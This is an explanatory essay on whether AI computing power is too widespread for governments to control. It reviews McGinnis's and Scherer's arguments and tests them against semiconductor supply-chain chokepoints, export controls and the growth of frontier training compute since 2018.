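# Was computing power too widespread to control? An argument against slowing AI, tested on events since 2018

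## The argument in 2016–2018 that computing power was too widespread to control

The diffuse-compute premise is the claim that the computers and know-how for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are too widespread for anyone to control, so nobody can slow AI down. Versions of it appeared in American law reviews from 2010, and around 2018 people still commonly used it to dismiss proposals to restrict or pause AI development. Most of the claim is about physical and commercial facts: who can get the machines, what they cost, and whether an outsider can tell what they are doing. Evidence can therefore count for or against it, and a good deal has emerged since 2018.

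### Compute, training and chips

Most current AI systems are models, computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A computer sets these numbers by working through a large body of examples, such as labelled photographs or text. It repeatedly compares the model's output with the output its developers want and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This process is called training, and the whole computation that turns the data into a finished model is a training run. A frontier run is one of the largest of its time. Using the finished model to answer questions or do tasks is called inference. A single use takes far less computation than training, though a model with millions of users can need a great deal in total.

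Compute is the computing power used for training or inference. Its usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers describe a training run by its total FLOP and a machine by the number of FLOP it can do per second. Older texts write the speed as "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the total. Given enough time and memory, a slow machine can finish any run that a fast one can, but the result may be years out of date by then.

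An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations of AI. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which a chip can split into many small pieces and do at the same time. The central processor of an ordinary computer does a few things at a time, quickly, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple operations at once, which suits AI very well. Chip firms first designed GPUs to draw the images in video games. Firms such as Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, now sell GPUs designed for data centres as well as cards for gamers.

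### What McGinnis and Scherer argued

Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in 2000 for "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should abandon the technologies that could lead to machines beyond its control. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, replied in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that this would require legal prohibitions, and that they would certainly fail.

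McGinnis had two reasons. The first was military rivalry. Computing power gives states an advantage in war, so they will not give it up unilaterally, and if the United States did, AI would only become more attractive to hostile governments. The second was that nobody could check compliance with a treaty. Inspectors had failed to keep Iran and North Korea away from nuclear technology, and he thought AI a far harder case. Building a bomb involves relatively few technologies and a lot of infrastructure, while strong AI (machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought) might be reached by many routes, some still unknown. People could do AI research in a garage. The institutions doing it were "no richer than colleges", and perhaps it needed even fewer resources. For the same reason, he doubted that a government could enforce a ban on its own residents, particularly when the inventions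 would be so lucrative.

The essay says that last point holds "at least at current levels of technology". McGinnis expected computers to match the hardware capacity of a human brain between 2025 and 2030, based on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. He noted that a mobile phone in 2010 had a thousand times the computing power of everything at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1965, at a millionth of the cost. He used the comparison to argue that strong AI was plausible, but it also supports the premise that computing power is too widespread to control. If a phone can outperform all of a university's computers from 45 years earlier, any rule that restricts "powerful" computers has to keep raising its threshold or it will eventually cover phones.

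The fullest statement of the premise came from Matthew Scherer, an attorney in private practice. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, quoted the line about colleges and said that it overstated the resources a person needed. Anyone with a reasonably modern personal computer, or even a smartphone, and an internet connection could contribute from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. He gave four properties of AI development that make it hard to regulate in advance:

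- *Discreet*: the work needs little visible infrastructure.
- *Diffuse*: the people working on a single component may be far away from one another.
- *Discrete*: different people may design the separate components at different times and places, without any conscious coordination.
- *Opaque*: the inner workings may stay secret, and outsiders may be unable to reverse-engineer them.

His main example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that anyone can use or propose changes to. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes. On one day that month nine people made nineteen of them, and the profiles that gave a location listed Switzerland, France, the United States and India. People who improve such a library usually don't know who will use it or what they will build with it.

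Scherer contrasted AI with the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century, such as nuclear power, mass-produced goods and large-scale chemical production. Those required expensive plants, so apart from governments only large corporations could create the danger, and the people who ran the plants had to be on site. Regulators could therefore easily tell who was involved and where they were. The participants in an AI project might be in several countries with no contract between them, and one country's rules might have little effect on the project. Large companies could also move their AI work abroad if they found their home country's rules too intrusive, because the infrastructure was cheap and physically small.

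Scherer nevertheless proposed an agency that would certify AI systems. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, and everyone else would face strict liability (a duty to pay for harm regardless of fault). He also noted reasons his own account might be wrong. Large companies were already leading the field. Google had paid $500 million for the British laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 and bought more than a dozen AI and robotics firms over 2013 and 2014. Scale would matter most, he wrote, if computing power turned out to be crucial to more sophisticated AI. Governments, state-owned enterprises, large research institutions and big corporations ran nearly all the leading supercomputers, and if that continued, national governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI "for many years".

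The best statement of the premise therefore includes the condition under which it fails. Scherer's evidence also supports less than others could use it to argue. The scikit-learn figures count people who contributed code, and writing code takes only a laptop. The figures don't show whether the same laptop can train a system as good as the best in the world. In 2016 the difference was easy to ignore because much impressive AI still ran on modest machines.

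### Why the premise was reasonable

McGinnis's own examples of progress were typical of their time. One was the computer that beat the world's best chess player in 1997, which IBM, a very rich company, had built. The other was cars that drove themselves through city traffic. A car from Carnegie Mellon University won the United States Defense Department's 2007 contest for such cars.

The strongest support came two years after his essay. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a model, later known as AlexNet, in ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. AlexNet's five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. AlexNet was a neural network, as most leading systems have been since, and its unprecedented margin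 persuaded much of the field to move to that kind of model.

The Toronto group trained AlexNet on about 1.2 million images in five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards that cost several hundred dollars each. Each card could do at most about 1.6 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so two of them running at full speed for five and a half days would have completed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The real total was lower, because no program keeps a chip fully busy.

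Scherer's notes give two computer speeds for comparison. A typical laptop of 2012 could do 50 billion operations a second, and Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that headed the world ranking of supercomputers when he was writing, could do 33.86 million billion. At those speeds, the 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations behind the result that redirected the field would take the laptop about a year and Tianhe-2 about 45 seconds. (The comparison is rough because the ratings use different number formats.) To prevent that result by controlling hardware, a government would have had to control the market for video game hardware.

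Anyone who generalised from AlexNet in 2016 was therefore relying on the most important result of the period, but the Toronto paper itself warned against doing so. It reported that GPU memory and the training time the researchers would tolerate had limited the size of the network. They expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone to improve the results. If they were right, the next groups to lead the field would be those that could buy more hardware, and two gaming cards would soon not be enough.

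### A different argument: competition

Some people thought AI could not be slowed because of competition, rather than because computing power was widespread. In 2016, Paul Christiano set out the case for prosaic alignment, the attempt to make advanced AI do what its developers want, on the assumption that they will build it with existing methods and without some unforeseen insight into intelligence. He was working at OpenAI in 2018 when the careers organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast episode *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. He traced the danger to competition: "you can't take it slow because other people aren't taking it slow."

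Christiano began by imagining a world with perfectly secure property, where a person who worried about AI could keep to their own land and resources and develop the technology as slowly and carefully as they liked. In the actual world, he argued, faster technological progress brings a larger share of everything, most of which nobody has claimed yet, so whoever goes slowly ends up with a smaller share even if no one attacks them. He thought "arms race" was too narrow a name for this, because it affects far more than conflicts between states. He also thought competition was only one cause of the problem, since people want nicer things next year and many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even without competitors. He guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large.

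Christiano's argument from competition doesn't depend on who owns the world's computers. If two companies owned every AI chip, each could still refuse to slow down for fear of the other. Disproving the claim that computing power is widespread therefore doesn't refute his argument, and anyone who wants to slow AI has to answer it separately, as Katja Grace tried to do in a 2022 essay.

The two arguments affect each other, though. Competitors can sometimes agree to hold back, although Christiano described himself as very uncertain how feasible such agreements would be. How many parties must sign, and whether they can check on one another, depends a great deal on how widespread the means of building AI are. Five companies with enormous data centres might manage an agreement that five million people with gaming computers could not. This is presumably why the older texts combine the arguments.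 McGinnis needed rivalry to explain why states would not want a ban, and the possibility of building AI in garages to explain why a ban would not work even if they did. When Scherer describes firms moving abroad, he quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that laws against human-level AI would merely ensure that somebody else got it first.

Christiano's writing from 2016 does not fit well with the premise that computing power was too widespread to control. *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano 2016) argues that solving the technical problem of controlling AI is valuable but only delays the day when the world needs global coordination. Someone who believed that nobody could ever control dangerous technology would have had little reason to put it that way.

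Readers raised the premise while discussing the post online. One questioned whether powerful AI would require a mature industrial process that is hard to set up from scratch. This reader suggested that anyone with a programming environment might be able to create it, in which case the comparison with nuclear weapons would not hold. Another thought that the world could not prevent dangerous uses of technology without AI doing incredibly intrusive work everywhere. Someone who referred to the post's claims as his own, presumably Christiano, replied to this second reader by describing a single authority that alone has advanced technology. It would control the powerful computers needed to run an AI, the semiconductor manufacturing needed to build those computers, and the advanced manufacturing and chemical synthesis needed to build a semiconductor factory, so nobody else could do any of these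 things. The authority would spend most of its effort guarding factories and data centres. It would also have to stop criminals from setting up a parallel industry, but setting one up would take hundreds of people working together, and states already watch for groups of that size.

Several readers were appalled and called the idea a dictatorship. The writer answered that he had described something imaginable and was not recommending it. Someone also objected that nuclear controls had failed to stop North Korea, and the reply was that they had stopped most countries, though not all. The exchange shows that the idea of controlling AI through hardware existed in 2016, two years before Tim Hwang's paper on the subject. Neither side had much evidence about how the semiconductor industry works.

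### Four claims and an inference

"Too widespread to control" bundles together several things that could be true or false independently. The premise is easier to test as four claims:

1. Many people and organisations can make or buy the hardware.
2. Many can afford to work at the frontier.
3. Outsiders cannot see who is doing the work.
4. The know-how spreads freely.

The claim about hardware draws on Scherer's off-the-shelf components and personal computers, the claim about cost on the colleges, the claim about visibility on the garage and the train station, and the claim about know-how on the open-source libraries. Two of Scherer's four properties, discreteness and opacity, matter less here. They mostly make it hard for courts to decide whom to blame after an AI system has caused harm, which has little to do with the pace of development.

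The four claims are meant to support the conclusion that "nobody can slow AI" in roughly this way. To slow a technology, a government must control something developers cannot do without. It might withhold a scarce input, license a small number of firms, inspect the sites where the work happens, or keep the method secret. But if hardware is everywhere, there is no scarce input, and if frontier work is cheap, there are too many developers to license. If the work is invisible, there is nothing to inspect, and if the know-how is public, there is no secret to keep. A law would then bind only the people who chose to obey it, and the work would continue elsewhere.

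The argument needs nearly all of its premises, and one false premise may be enough to make government control possible. For example, even if every method were published, control could still work if only a few places had the machines to apply it. The argument also depends on how many "many" is, because regulators cope with thousands of banks but could not cope with every owner of a graphics card. Finally, McGinnis was attacking a worldwide ban, which a single secret project could defeat. That objection does not automatically apply to slowing AI, because a policy that delayed the leading developers by two years would count as slowing it even if hobbyists and a few determined states ignored the policy.

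If computing power was not too widespread to control, that would remove one objection to slowing AI. It would not prove that governments can slow AI, because rivalry might still stop anyone from using the control they had over computing power.

Each claim needs different evidence to test it. The hardware claim is the easiest to satisfy because "make or buy" can be met in two ways, and a country with no chip factories can import chips. Refuting it would require evidence that very few firms can make the chips, and that those firms or their governments can refuse buyers and keep them from getting access another way. Large-scale smuggling, or renting the same chips over a network from another country, would support the claim. So would a leading model trained on consumer gaming cards.

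The falling price of computation is poor evidence by itself for the claim about cost. Moore's law makes any fixed task cheaper, so a student can now repeat AlexNet for very little, but the work at the frontier changes from year to year. A better test is how much each year's largest runs cost and how many organisations pay for them. If that cost rises faster than hardware prices fall, and only a handful of companies still pay it, the claim is false even if last year's results get cheaper for everybody. Cheap copies still matter to someone worried about misuse of existing abilities, but less to someone who wants to delay new ones.

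Whether outsiders can detect frontier training depends on whether it now requires large facilities, as a nuclear plant does, or can still be done in a garage. The claim that nobody can see the work would be weaker if training took place in large buildings with heavy power connections, which show up in satellite images, planning files or chip orders. It would be stronger if someone completed a frontier run on scattered ordinary machines, or if large clusters kept turning up that no outsider had known about. Even observers who can find a data centre and estimate its capacity may not know whether its machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

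The claim about know-how would be weakened if organisations with plenty of chips and money failed for years to match the leaders because they did not know the leaders' methods. Quick imitation through published papers, departing employees or models that anyone can download would support it. Know-how also affects hardware controls, because it includes methods that reach a given ability with less computation. As these methods spread, the same restricted supply of chips can do more. A government could fully control the chips that today's methods require, and some years later people could do the same work on chips it had not restricted.

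## How AI chips are made and where only a few firms can do the work

Whether anyone can control computer hardware depends more on where it comes from than on where people use it, such as McGinnis's garage or Scherer's dorm room. The chips for frontier AI come from very few places. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, maps the industry using mostly 2019 figures. It reports that making a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings. Newer figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses company accounts and analysts' reports to work out how many AI chips firms make and what goes into them.

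### From design to server

Engineers turn a list of requirements for an AI chip into an abstract model of the circuit, then use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn the model into a layout that fixes the place of every transistor. A modern chip has billions of transistors, too many to place by hand. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at firms with tens of thousands of employees. Google took 27 months to go from the first version of its AI chip, the TPU, to the second, and 15 months for each of the next two, and a firm starting from nothing would need longer.

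Chip design has more competitors than most of the later steps. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips by the end of 2025 and supplied over 66 per cent of the computing power in use. Google came second. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei had smaller shares, and Huawei's was roughly 6 per cent of the chips of 2025. But the EDA software used to design chips came almost entirely from American firms, which had 96 per cent of that market in 2019.

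Most chip designers don't own factories. They send their design files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always run by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Designers lay out a chip for one manufacturing process, using technical data from the foundry, so switching foundries means redoing much of the work.

The foundry begins with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines put down a thin film and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate onto the wafer, which leaves the pattern in the photoresist. Other machines etch the pattern into the film underneath, strip off the photoresist and polish the surface flat for the next layer. A chip may have dozens of layers, and making them takes hundreds of steps. The wafer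 stays in one piece throughout, so the foundry makes dozens of chips at once.

The industry labels each generation of this technology by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Today's leading AI chips come from the 5 and 3 nanometre generations. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts TSMC's share of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below at about 90 per cent, with a range of 85 to 95 per cent. Samsung and Intel are its only competitors. Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, though it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany.

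A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, according to the podcast SuperDataScience. Getting it to produce leading chips is harder. In 2021, after years of state support, China's best chipmaker, SMIC, was making a small quantity of 14 nanometre chips. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) placed these chips three generations and six years behind the leaders. Intel, which had made leading chips for decades, did not expect to match TSMC's 5 nanometre chips of 2020 until 2022 or early 2023.

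An AI chip can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Designers therefore surround it with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips connected by wires running vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025.

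High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has proved harder to make than a 2021 assessment of memory by Khan and colleagues suggested. They considered memory easier to make than processors, and thought that designing it was unlikely to remain a major obstacle for China. Epoch AI lists HBM among the components that China finds difficult to produce, and even an established maker can fall behind. In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang found in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that Micron trailed its two Korean rivals in the newest generation of HBM. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the chip industry.

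The processor and its memory must then be joined into one component. TSMC does this with CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which sets them side by side on a thin slice of silicon with much denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. TSMC has nearly all of this business too, but other firms can do at least some of it. Nvidia has used the American packaging company Amkor for some of its H200 chips, and Google and Amazon have adopted an alternative from Intel to differing degrees. Capacity can also grow fairly quickly. TSMC could package between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later.

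In the last steps, companies test the chips, mount them on circuit boards and build the boards into servers. Contract manufacturers that already make ordinary servers, such as Foxconn, can do the final assembly. Khan and colleagues found that conventional packaging and testing had the lowest barriers to entry of any part of the industry. Chinese firms already had 14 per cent of that work in 2019, so restricting these steps would give a government little control.

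### Why newcomers have such trouble

The supply chain is narrowest at the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that TSMC buys, which only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. A lithography machine can print finer patterns in one exposure if it uses light of a shorter wavelength. EUV machines, the most advanced type, use light of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used by the second most advanced type. Khan and colleagues wrote that the older type could mass-produce chips down to the 7 nanometre generation and that factories needed EUV for the 5 nanometre generation. In 2019, only ASML and Nikon of Japan made the older type.

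Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so ASML's machine has to send it through a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, the machine fires a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Two German firms supply key parts: Trumpf makes the laser and Zeiss makes the mirrors. A competitor would therefore have to replace ASML's suppliers as well as ASML. The machine weighs 165 tons and has about 100,000 parts. Intel, Samsung and TSMC, which compete with one another, all invested in ASML to get the technology developed.

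China's own lithography company, SMEE, was a newcomer that still had far to go in 2021. It had reportedly built a machine for the 90 nanometre generation, but Chinese factories were not yet using it for mass production. It also planned a 28 nanometre machine for 2021 or 2022. Khan and colleagues warned that it may take years more to turn a working prototype into a machine factories can rely on, because the machine must also be fast, cheap to run and almost free of errors.

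A firm that owns the machines still has to learn to use them well. Suppose a chip has to pass through 500 steps, each of which spoils one chip in a thousand. About 61 per cent of the chips will work at the end. If each step spoils five in a thousand, only about 8 per cent will. (These rates are invented, and real factories measure defects differently, but errors do multiply like this.) Two factories with identical equipment could differ this much, and the one with more errors would go bankrupt. Engineers bring the error rate down by running wafers, inspecting them and tracing each fault to its cause. Much of what they learn stays in their heads, so nobody can download and read it the way Scherer's volunteers could all read scikit-learn's code.

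TSMC itself struggled with its first 3 nanometre process, which gave poor yields and cost too much. Most customers waited for a second version that needs far fewer EUV layers.

The foundry with the most customers extends its lead because it processes the most wafers and so gets the most practice. A newcomer needs that practice to improve, but has trouble attracting customers until it has improved. Khan and colleagues described foundries as a winner-take-all business, noting that in 2021 TSMC's revenue per wafer was rising quickly while that of several smaller foundries fell. Chinese foundries also had trouble attracting foreign chip designers because their advanced capacity was limited and of poor quality.

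Cost is another barrier to making advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reports that a new factory may cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that chipmakers hesitate to expand because they will bear the loss if demand collapses. GlobalFoundries, the leading American foundry, stopped developing newer generations in 2018 and stayed at 12 nanometres. Around 2020, China was subsidising its chip industry by about $15 billion a year. At that time, SMIC's 14 nanometre line could process 6,000 wafers a month, or 0.2 per cent of the world's capacity at 16 nanometres and below.

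### What limits production in 2026

Nvidia's new GPU for 2026, Rubin, depends on inputs in tight supply. Each one needs silicon from TSMC's 3 nanometre lines, 288 gigabytes of HBM and packaging, for which there is a queue.

All the main families of AI chips were moving to the 3 nanometre generation in 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nanometre wafers that year, with most of the rest going to smartphones and PCs. TSMC's production lines were full and it had no spare cleanroom space (the dust-free halls that chipmaking equipment needs), so it would be unable to meet demand for about two years. Until then, AI firms could get more wafers only if other customers gave some up.

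Phone makers, which accounted for 437,000 of the year's wafers, were the obvious source of wafers for more AI chips. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if a quarter of those wafers went to AI chips, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubins, or about 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. The Rubin figure works out to only about six per wafer, probably because each Rubin combines more than one large piece of silicon and because the processors and network chips beside it in a server are made on the same production lines.

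TSMC shipped between 385,000 and 400,000 of these wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate it would make about 1.6 million in a year, including over 900,000 for AI. Moving a quarter of the phone makers' wafers, or about 109,000, to AI would increase AI's supply by about 12 per cent, or somewhat less if TSMC's total output grew during the year.

Those extra Rubins would also need about 1.6 billion gigabits of HBM. The forecasts by Chiam and colleagues imply a total HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits in 2026, so the three memory makers would have to make roughly 5 per cent more. The increase is less than 12 per cent because Nvidia was still making more of its older Blackwell chips, which use HBM but come from a different TSMC line. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so making the extra HBM would mean giving up ordinary memory equal to between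 1 and 2 per cent of world demand. The firms could do that, but they had sold out of HBM, and ordinary memory had become so expensive that HBM was no longer clearly the better business.

Packaging was the least serious of the three problems. The market researcher TrendForce, cited in the newsletter TechSoda, estimated that TSMC would fall short of demand by about 20 per cent early in 2026 and about 10 per cent at the end of the year.

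Analysts disagree about whether wafers or memory limited AI chip production more. Chiam and colleagues called TSMC's 3 nanometre capacity one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest, and memory the next. In May, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) named memory as the bottleneck and expected it to remain so through 2027. The disagreement makes little difference, since a firm that got extra wafers would immediately run short of memory. Even taking a quarter of the phone makers' wafers, which Chiam and colleagues treated as an extreme case, would raise the supply of the newest AI chips by only about a tenth. These numbers are model estimates, and the companies publish few of the inputs.

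### Which bottlenecks a government could use

To decide who gets AI chips, a government needs a production step that only a few firms can do, however high the price goes. A shortage alone isn't enough, because it makes everybody wait or pay more. The two often occur together, but a shortage can ease while the work stays with a few firms. In late 2024 packaging was the tightest step. TSMC expanded, and by the end of 2025 the packaging shortage had eased and the pressure had moved to memory, but TSMC was still almost the only firm doing the packaging.

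Rising prices help distinguish a temporary shortage from a lasting dependence on a few firms. When high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ran short, customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to equip them. That money would buy more HBM from one of the three firms that already make it. EUV machines are among the most expensive tools in a chip factory, but no second maker has appeared.

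ASML is the hardest firm in the chain to replace, followed by TSMC in fabrication. Three firms in two countries make the memory, and any one of the firms could weaken a restriction by the others by continuing to sell. TSMC's hold on packaging is weaker than it looks, because buyers could turn to Amkor or Intel. Nvidia is the easiest to replace, as Google's and Amazon's chips show, although a buyer refused by Nvidia would usually still need a chip made by TSMC.

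The steps also differ in how quickly a restriction would work. Refusing to sell finished chips takes effect almost at once, while refusing to sell a lithography machine hinders a factory that might have opened years later and doesn't affect chips from existing factories. HBM and advanced packaging are also useful targets for a regulator because AI uses nearly all of them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 per cent of both in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor wafers. (Epoch AI's explorer gives a lower figure for packaging, 80 to 85 per cent.) A limit on HBM would therefore barely affect phone makers, whereas a limit on wafers would have to distinguish AI chips from phone chips, which TSMC can do from the design files it receives.

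Buyers who see a restriction coming can stock up. Samsung alone shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before American controls blocked such sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, about 38 per cent of the world's HBM that quarter went to buyers other than the four American designers, which fits reports of Chinese stockpiling.

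No government controls the whole supply chain. In 2019 American firms produced 39 per cent of its value, firms in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Europe another 53 per cent, and Chinese firms 6 per cent. The United States had no maker of EUV machines and no leading foundry, but its firms sold nearly all the design software and 44 per cent of the factory tools. The United States could obstruct almost anyone, but it would need the cooperation of several allies to reliably block a determined buyer. In 2021 Khan recommended that the allies deny China advanced lithography machines. The Netherlands was already withholding EUV machines from China.

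A state that those allies shut out could not secretly build its own supply. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody can make frontier AI chips in a secret factory today, because such a factory is too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. They add that secret production may become easier if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, since less advanced chips would then be enough.

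### Gaming cards and chips already in use

Consumer graphics cards are still easy to buy. Nvidia and AMD sell them by the million, and AlexNet was trained on two of them. Production of new cards depends on the same sort of chokepoints as production of AI chips, since Nvidia and AMD dominated the design of such GPUs in 2019 and a foundry has to make them. A government could therefore restrict them in principle, but it would have to ration a consumer product, which serious proposals avoid. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, advise leaving small-scale computing alone. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer cards from their analysis and say more research is needed on whether such cards could be used to break an agreement. In practice, gaming cards will stay widely available, and how much that matters depends on whether people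 can combine enough of them for a frontier training run.

Chips already sold are harder to control through the factories, because ASML and TSMC cannot take them back. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, not counting gaming cards. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts several years, so many chips from 2023 and earlier are probably still running. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. About 1.1 million more were in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unidentified owners.

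Existing chips matter less the longer the restriction lasts. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows the computing power of newly sold chips doubling about every nine months. If that continued for two years, the total in use would grow roughly sixfold. If governments instead stopped all new sales, the owners of existing chips would keep them but would end the two years with about a sixth of the computing power they would otherwise have had. They could still train models and improve their methods, but they could not keep adding hardware.

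A government can also regulate the chips within its borders without their manufacturer's help. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The US government can regulate the data centres that house it, but it cannot easily control chips that have already been resold abroad.

The claim that computing power is too widespread to control is false when applied to making the hardware. One company makes the essential machine, another makes nearly all the processors, and three make the memory. But anyone can buy a gaming card, and millions of AI chips are already outside the control of the firms that made them. Still, anyone who wants tens of thousands of new AI chips depends, directly or through someone else, on a supply chain that a few firms and governments can cut off. Whether they can stop a determined buyer from getting smuggled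 chips or renting chips in another country depends on enforcement.

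## How frontier training came to be done by a handful of companies

The small number of chipmakers would matter less if anyone could train a leading model on a few chips, as the Toronto group did in 2012. In May 2018, when people were still arguing that computing power was too widespread to control, OpenAI published evidence that a few chips would no longer be enough. *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

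### How OpenAI measured the growth

The analysis behind that figure, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, covers well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, the researchers counted the additions and multiplications needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the chips' speed, which they usually assumed was a third of the maximum. For AlexNet they could use both methods. Counting operations gave about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the chip method gave about 5 × 10¹⁷, assuming the two gaming cards ran at a third of their top speed. The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is precise enough for measuring a 300,000-fold change.

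AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, was at the top of the range. Multiplying AlexNet's total by 300,000 puts its training compute at about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Chips became faster over those years, but most of the growth came because researchers found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

The same post also contains some support for the premise. OpenAI believed that buying the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, which a well-off university could have afforded. The post also listed important results that had needed very little compute, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which took only about fifteen times as much as AlexNet. In 2018 a small group could still invent something important on modest machines, though it could no longer match the largest runs.

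### What happened to the trend

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs would stop soon. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at that pace would soon become unaffordable, and he was closer to the truth. According to Epoch AI, nobody published a model of similar scale to AlphaGo Zero until Google's Meena in 2020. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated that the computing power used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. At the old rate, it would have doubled about ten times.

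Growth then slowed but remained very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows training compute for frontier language models rising about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. For a wider set of notable models, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute had grown tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero onwards, the largest training run by then would have been more than a thousand times bigger than GPT-4's.

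The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about a billion times AlexNet's total, and the two gaming cards in Toronto would have needed some 15 million years to finish it.

Outsiders have to estimate most of these numbers. Epoch AI calculates the compute used in a training run from the size of the model and its data if the developer has disclosed them, or from the number of chips and the length of the run. When neither is known, it estimates compute from the model's test scores. Estimates made from test scores were off by an average factor of 2.2 when checked against models whose compute was known. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate, which is based on hardware and training time, as low-precision.

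There appears to be no public estimate of the computing power used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, apart from guesses on internet forums. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having limited data on closed models since early 2025. If training compute grew fivefold in the year after Grok 4, it would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is an extrapolation that only the companies can check.

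### What it costs to compete

Falling hardware prices have offset only part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, while the cost of training has multiplied by about 3.5 each year. This pattern would refute the claim that many can afford to work at the frontier.

A single training run can still cost relatively little. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Hundreds of organisations could afford that. But a developer has to do a great deal of computing before it knows what to put into the final run. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of the 2024 money went on research and experiments, according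 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, including the compute that answers its users' questions. McGinnis's laboratories, "no richer than colleges", could not afford spending on this scale.

Data centres have grown along with training budgets. Epoch AI measures a site by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre GPU, needed to match its rated speed. By its count, the largest known site in August 2024, run by Google, was equivalent to 80,000 H100s, and the record has since doubled every seven months. In late 2026 Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, first with about 1.1 million.

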